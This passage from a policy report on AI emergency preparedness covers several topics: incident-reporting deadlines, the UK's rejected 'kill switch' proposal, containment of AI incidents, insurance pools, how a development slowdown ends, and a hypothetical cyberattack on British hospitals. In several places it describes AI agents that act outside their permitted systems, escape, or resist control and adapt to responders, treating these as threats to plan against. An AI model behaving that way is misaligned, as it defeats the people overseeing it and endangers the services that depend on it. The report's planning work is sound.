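Governments have made more progress on reporting. The table combines AI laws with a European law on the security of digital products.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
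| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since September 2026 | Severe incidents, and flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 24 hours for a first warning |

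The voluntary EU code treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

A short deadline does little good if a company is slow to notice the incident. In July, a deadline counted from when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own would have started four days too late. Regulators could also require companies to keep records that agents can't edit, and could test how quickly staff notice a staged incident.

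The reports also go to different places. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act report through a single European platform, which replaces several separate notifications, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). No platform combines AI incident reports from Europe and the United States, so officials on each side might have only part of the evidence during the first day of a fast-moving attack.

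### Who may order a shutdown

Someone also needs the legal power to act on a report. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that ministers be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models in a crisis, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Some MPs later backed adding a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. This would be a power to close data centres and computer systems if AI posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

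The government rejected the proposal in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere. That objection is good when the attacker is abroad with a downloaded model, but much weaker when the faulty model runs in a British data centre or when British hospitals and banks give it access to their systems.

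Ministers have sought narrower powers instead. Amendments published in August would let them order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products or to disable them (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). An October amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government planned to follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. These powers would help officials investigate a model and remove a risky supplier, but it is less clear that a minister could use them to stop a model within an hour.

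In the United States, a bill that would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt AI work was still a draft in December. Outside evaluators also relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* noted that companies granted this access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

An emergency that crosses borders needs agreements between governments too. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, thinks rapid progress may become possible only when an AI crisis creates a narrow opening, so it recommends drafting agreements beforehand that governments can take "off the shelf". Some institutions could act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, already has arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis, and Chatham House suggests extending them to shocks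 caused by AI.

### Containment

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides incidents into accidental and adversarial ones, because they call for different responses.

In an accidental incident, AI systems get out of control without trying to defeat anybody. For example, many trading or purchasing agents might react to one another faster than people could follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those in stock markets. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide in the moment whether to stop. AI companies could install similar circuit-breakers for large groups of agents now.

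In an adversarial incident, a model is resisting control and may adapt to whatever responders do. Gruetzemacher favours planned steps of increasing severity, which officials would have to authorise. These steps might begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and end in the worst cases with large shutdowns. Responders would also have to remove the threat before restoring normal service, or the incident could start again.

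Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although responders can't contain something they haven't noticed. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a model controls a lot of resources before anyone sees the danger. That risk is a reason to give agents little access from the start.

Large shutdowns would also hurt people. A power cut could kill patients on life support, and a network failure could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine. Officials might therefore wait too long to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more willing if they knew the country could get through it. For example, a shutdown would be easier to order if hospitals could run for three days without outside networks.

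### Avoid, defend and remedy

The GovAI paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general way to look for such measures. It divides the path to an AI disaster into five stages: a company develops an ability, the ability becomes available to others, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Slowdowns and safeguards on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three, without trying to change which abilities are already available.

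A criminal might use AI to write convincing personal emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to spot such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can *remedy* the harm, perhaps with false documents it planted among the real ones to make the stolen information less useful. The table gives Bernardi and colleagues' examples for larger threats.

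| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Agree internationally to track and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix flaws first | Backup power, repair drills, compensation |
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Label or detect AI-made content | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| Harmful decisions by AI without human oversight | Restrict automation in high-stakes jobs | Require human approval and audits | Remove the AI from its position |

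Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't rank them, so a planner with a limited budget still has to estimate how much harm each one would prevent. They recommend a cycle, repeated as AI changes, of assessing the risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. A slowdown would give governments time to repeat the cycle more often before the next generation of models arrived.

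### Defences that help with or without a slowdown

Some defences are worth having however quickly AI develops, because they work against human attackers and against both old and new models. Patching, or installing fixes for software flaws, is the clearest example. Smith reports that in October 2026 someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 percent of websites use. Finding the flaw was useful, but each site still had to install the fix.

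Delays in installing security fixes matter more now that attackers can use AI to turn a fix into a working attack. If attackers need one day to do this, a hospital that installs fixes once a month is exposed for an average of about 14 days after each release, compared with about two and a half days if it installs them weekly. Governments could pay for the staff and test equipment that small hospitals and water companies need to patch faster. Many also run old machines that no longer receive fixes, and these need replacing or disconnecting.

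For biological threats, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The biosecurity experts forecast a much lower risk of epidemics when they assumed such screening and stronger safeguards on AI models. Many big suppliers already screen orders, but Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and a determined customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening software also needs regular updates. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers, AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins got past some screening tools. After an update, the tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

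Manual fallbacks limit the damage when computers fail. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most people had it back within six hours. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover. Hospitals likewise need to be able to work from paper records, with staff who have recently practised doing so.

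National resilience programmes already support some of this work. The European Union encourages households to be able to manage for 72 hours without help, and Finland keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medicine. By the end of 2026, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60 percent of each region's demand within a day of a total blackout, and all demand within five days. None of these programmes was designed for AI, and most don't need to be. But a plan to restart the grid should not rely on an AI model that the attack causing the blackout could also disable, so operators should check which of their recovery tools depend on AI models.

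### Insurance and compensation

Private insurance would probably cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Insurers can pay for a factory fire because few factories burn at the same time, but one faulty model or software flaw could hit thousands of policyholders at once. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, the analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Victims might have to wait for investigators to identify the attacker before they knew whether they were insured.

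Suing the AI company might not help much either. A catastrophe could easily cost more than the company was worth, and victims might struggle to prove whose model caused it. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a scheme based on nuclear law. Developers of frontier models would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a fixed limit, even if nobody could prove negligence, and would have to insure against that liability.

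American nuclear operators have worked under a similar arrangement since 1957. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute up to about $158 million for each large reactor they run, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any further losses. The arrangement worked well after Three Mile Island, when insurers opened a local office within days and paid evacuated families' living expenses. The damage from Fukushima far exceeded what such a pool could cover. TEPCO had 120 billion yen of coverage, and compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, so the Japanese government had to help finance the payments.

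An AI pool would have fewer members. If it had five, each would owe $20 billion to raise $100 billion, the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe. The disaster might bankrupt one of them and make it hard for the others to borrow, just when victims needed the money. Governments could reduce that problem by collecting part of the money in advance and promising public funds for losses above a set amount. A shared pool would at least give each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety.

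Open-weight models are harder to include in a liability scheme, partly because some of their developers are in countries that might not enforce a foreign court's decision. A public fund should therefore be able to pay victims first and recover what it can from the companies later.

### When a slowdown ends or collapses

The slowdown can fail too, so its rules should cover how it ends. If a 12-month slowdown expires automatically, companies can resume at full speed even if researchers have learned nothing. If it continues until every government agrees to end it, one government can prolong it indefinitely. A workable compromise would be to specify what evidence officials must review in month 10, who will judge it and what happens if they disagree. Companies could then restart in stages, with limits on research computing power, so that they don't immediately use all the hardware they have accumulated.

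An international agreement also needs rules for a member that leaves. New START allowed the United States or Russia to withdraw after three months' notice. That could be too short for AI, since a government might use those months to get its chips and staff ready for a race. The agreement should keep inspectors in place and forbid such preparations during the notice period. Members could also agree on graded responses to a suspected violation, starting with an urgent inspection and moving on to a halt in chip deliveries. The Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" provision let any participant start the return of UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Iran had already restricted inspections, so inspectors had lost much of their information before the sanctions returned.

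Plan A proposes a more drastic response to a collapse, which is to destroy the data centres built since the deal began. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo says the world could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then.

Under Gan's assumptions, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months at full speed would last about 8 months with ten times the computing power and about 3 months with a hundred times. In either case, emergency planners would lose most of their warning time.

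Destroying the new data centres would not undo everything, however, because researchers would keep what they had learned about training. If better methods made old chips 1.5 times as useful every year, then after five years each one would do the work that more than seven did at the start. People would also have come to depend on the new data centres. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, because AI does so much of the work. A president might reasonably refuse to destroy the machines that run hospitals and supply chains, and the other side would know it. The threat to destroy them becomes more believable if essential services can run on older data centres for a while.

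A gentler option than demolition would be hardware that restricts new chips to serving customers. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop retrofit kits that do this. The kits would be easier to use, though a government that had left the deal might find a way to remove them.

### A cyberattack in month 8

A hypothetical case shows how these arrangements work together. American frontier companies begin a 12-month slowdown in January 2027. On the Friday before Britain's August bank holiday, criminals use an open-weight model from a company outside the slowdown to exploit a flaw in software that manages computers remotely. By midnight, 400 British organisations have lost control of their systems, including 60 hospitals, several water companies and a payment processor. Responders do not yet know whether the attackers are criminals, a foreign state or escaped AI agents.

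| Period | Who acts | What had to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Hospital managers disconnect systems, switch to paper and divert ambulances. The National Cyber Security Centre leads the technical response and ministers meet. AI companies check whether their own agents are involved. | Authority for night managers to disconnect systems; paper forms; a phone list that works offline; a duty officer at each AI company |
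| First week | The software company issues a fix. Response teams help hospitals and water companies first. Banks and shops use other ways to pay. | An agreed order of priority; clean backups kept offline; contracts with extra specialists; legal permission to use strong AI models for defence |
| First month | Organisations rebuild their systems. A public fund makes first payments. Investigators publish early findings. Governments decide whether the attack changes the slowdown. | Money set aside; investigators with access to AI companies' records; written rules for ending or extending the slowdown |

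On the first day, the most useful decisions are local. A hospital manager who has to wait for permission from London may lose every system that was still working. National officials have to act before they know who is responsible. They can ask every AI company to confirm within hours whether its agents have been active outside their permitted systems. If no company has a duty officer or reliable records, officials may not get an answer for days.

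The response in the first week depends mostly on how many skilled people are available. The National Cyber Security Centre already handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, based on the 204 reported in its 2025 review (cited by POST, Parliament's science and technology office). If each of the 400 organisations needs one team for ten working days, the work comes to 4,000 team-days. That would take 30 teams about six months, or just over a month with 150 more teams on standby contracts. Even 30 teams could help all 60 hospitals within four weeks if they went there first, but only if someone had already decided that hospitals come before payment companies.

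The delay would do serious harm. In June 2024, a cyberattack on a single company that ran blood tests for London hospitals forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments and caused a shortage of the blood types that doctors can give without matching. Sixty hospitals in that position would be far less able to help one another.

Stronger AI could speed up the repairs. American companies would still have their unreleased models, and some of these might find related flaws faster than people could. The rules of the slowdown should authorize this use in advance, with a time limit and complete records. Otherwise lawyers might argue about it for days, or a company might use the emergency as an excuse to resume research.

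By the end of the month, some politicians would blame the slowdown for leaving defenders without better models, while others would say the attack proved the slowdown should last longer. The attack alone would not settle the argument, because the attackers used an existing model outside the slowdown. The rules could keep the original end date while independent assessors spent 30 days examining whether stronger models would have helped defenders more than attackers, and whether the attack had revealed a new danger in the paused models.

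### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

Britain's War Book listed the steps each government department would take when a war began. Its writers assumed that people who had never worked with it could pick it up and use it. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) recounts that in 1939 the civil servant Ronald Wells wrote that this theory had proved "fallacious". An AI plan may have the same problem if only the officials who wrote it have read it.

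Outsiders can look for other signs without seeing any secrets:

- The plan gives a task to a department but names no person, deputy or out-of-hours number.
- It relies on powers that Parliament or Congress has not yet passed.
- It has no budget for standby contracts, spare equipment or staff time.
- Responders would need the same networks or AI models that the attack disables.
- Nobody has ever switched off an important system to test the fallback.
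- Every exercise ends in success.

Measurements are better evidence of readiness than promises. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes choosing indicators that show how well a society could cope with advanced AI. For the August attack, these might include how many hours a hospital can work on paper, how long a water company takes to install an urgent fix and how many minutes an AI company's duty officer takes to answer. Inspectors could measure all three on unannounced visits and publish the results, with a deadline for fixing each failure.
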